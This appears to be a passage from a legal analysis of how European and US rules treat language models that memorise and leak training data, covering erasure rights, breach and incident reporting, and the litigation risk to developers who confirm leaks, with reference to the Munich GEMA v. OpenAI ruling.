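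The GDPR does not specify whether blocking someone's details in a model's output counts as erasing them from the model. If a model isn't anonymous, the people whose data it contains may have rights over it, including a right to erasure in some circumstances. KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disclosure* that this right is hard to apply to weights, which don't necessarily hold a person's details as a separate record, and find it unclear how people could exercise it completely.

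Legal opinion is also divided over memorised data that nobody has extracted. KC and colleagues describe one view that memorisation is already a form of data processing and needs a legal basis. Another view compares it to keeping records in a system that nobody has broken into, so the developer's main duty is to reduce the risk of a leak. KC and colleagues take a middle position, arguing that memorisation needs a justification from the start and that the harm grows as the data become easier to obtain. On that view, a filter would reduce the harm, but the developer would still need to justify the memorisation.

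Regulators can go further than an individual's request and, according to the Board's opinion, may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed training data or, if necessary, the model itself. The Board also suggests that developers could let people report memorised personal data and then consider unlearning it. This would give bystanders a way to report leaks that most security programmes lack, but the Board presents it as one possible safeguard and does not require it.

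### Must a developer report or repair a leak?

None of the main new European and American rules on AI and software security expressly requires a developer to report or repair a memorisation leak. Some could apply to particular cases:

| Rule | What it requires | Would it cover a memorisation leak? |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (voluntary) | Safeguards against infringing output; reports of serious incidents involving the most advanced models | Filters can meet the copyright commitment; a large leak of personal data might be a serious incident |
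| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reports of actively exploited vulnerabilities, since September 2026; repair duties from December 2027 | Only if the product is covered and the leak counts as a vulnerability |
| California's SB 53 | Reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Almost certainly not |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Almost certainly not |

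The code's copyright chapter also commits developers to providing a contact for complaints from authors and publishers. An author could use this contact to report that a model reproduces their novel, but the commitment concerns the model's outputs, so the developer would not have to remove the novel from the weights.

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software products, including the remote services those products need to work. A chatbot's phone app might therefore qualify, but a website-only service generally would not. Even for a covered product, a researcher's report would not normally trigger the duty to notify the authorities, which applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw. The duty to repair vulnerabilities, which takes effect later, could matter more if regulators accept that memorisation is a vulnerability. Developers that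 class memorisation leaks as model content would probably dispute this.

The California and New York laws address catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties or loss of control over a model. A leaked phone number falls far below that threshold.

The GDPR's older rules on data breaches may be the most useful. A company normally has to notify its regulator within 72 hours of learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. But the GDPR defines this as a breach of security, and it is debatable whether a model reciting its training data counts as one. The rules also wouldn't help a novelist whose book contains no personal data.

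### What a confirmation can cost

A developer that confirms a leak may supply evidence for a lawsuit. LG München I found OpenAI at least negligent, partly because of its contacts with researchers. In 2021, OpenAI had helped Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues confirm that more than 600 passages they had extracted from GPT-2 came from its training data. The court also noted that Nasr and colleagues had warned OpenAI about the leak from ChatGPT before publishing. Because the court found it negligent, OpenAI could not use a rule that lets some blameless infringers pay compensation instead of stopping the infringement.

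People involved in copyright disputes also follow this research closely. Cooper reports that actual and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* as evidence.

Lawyers might plausibly advise a developer to acknowledge a report politely and confirm as little as possible. None of the documented cases shows a developer withholding confirmation on such advice, and OpenAI, already facing copyright suits, confirmed Dropbox's findings in 2024.

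Silence would give a developer only limited protection. The Munich court treated the researchers' advance warning as evidence of what OpenAI knew, and a developer has still been warned even if it doesn't reply. When the court refused OpenAI more time to comply, it also counted against the company the year that had passed since GEMA's complaint. A developer that receives a credible report therefore has a legal reason to start work on a fix, even if it also has a legal reason to say little about what it found.
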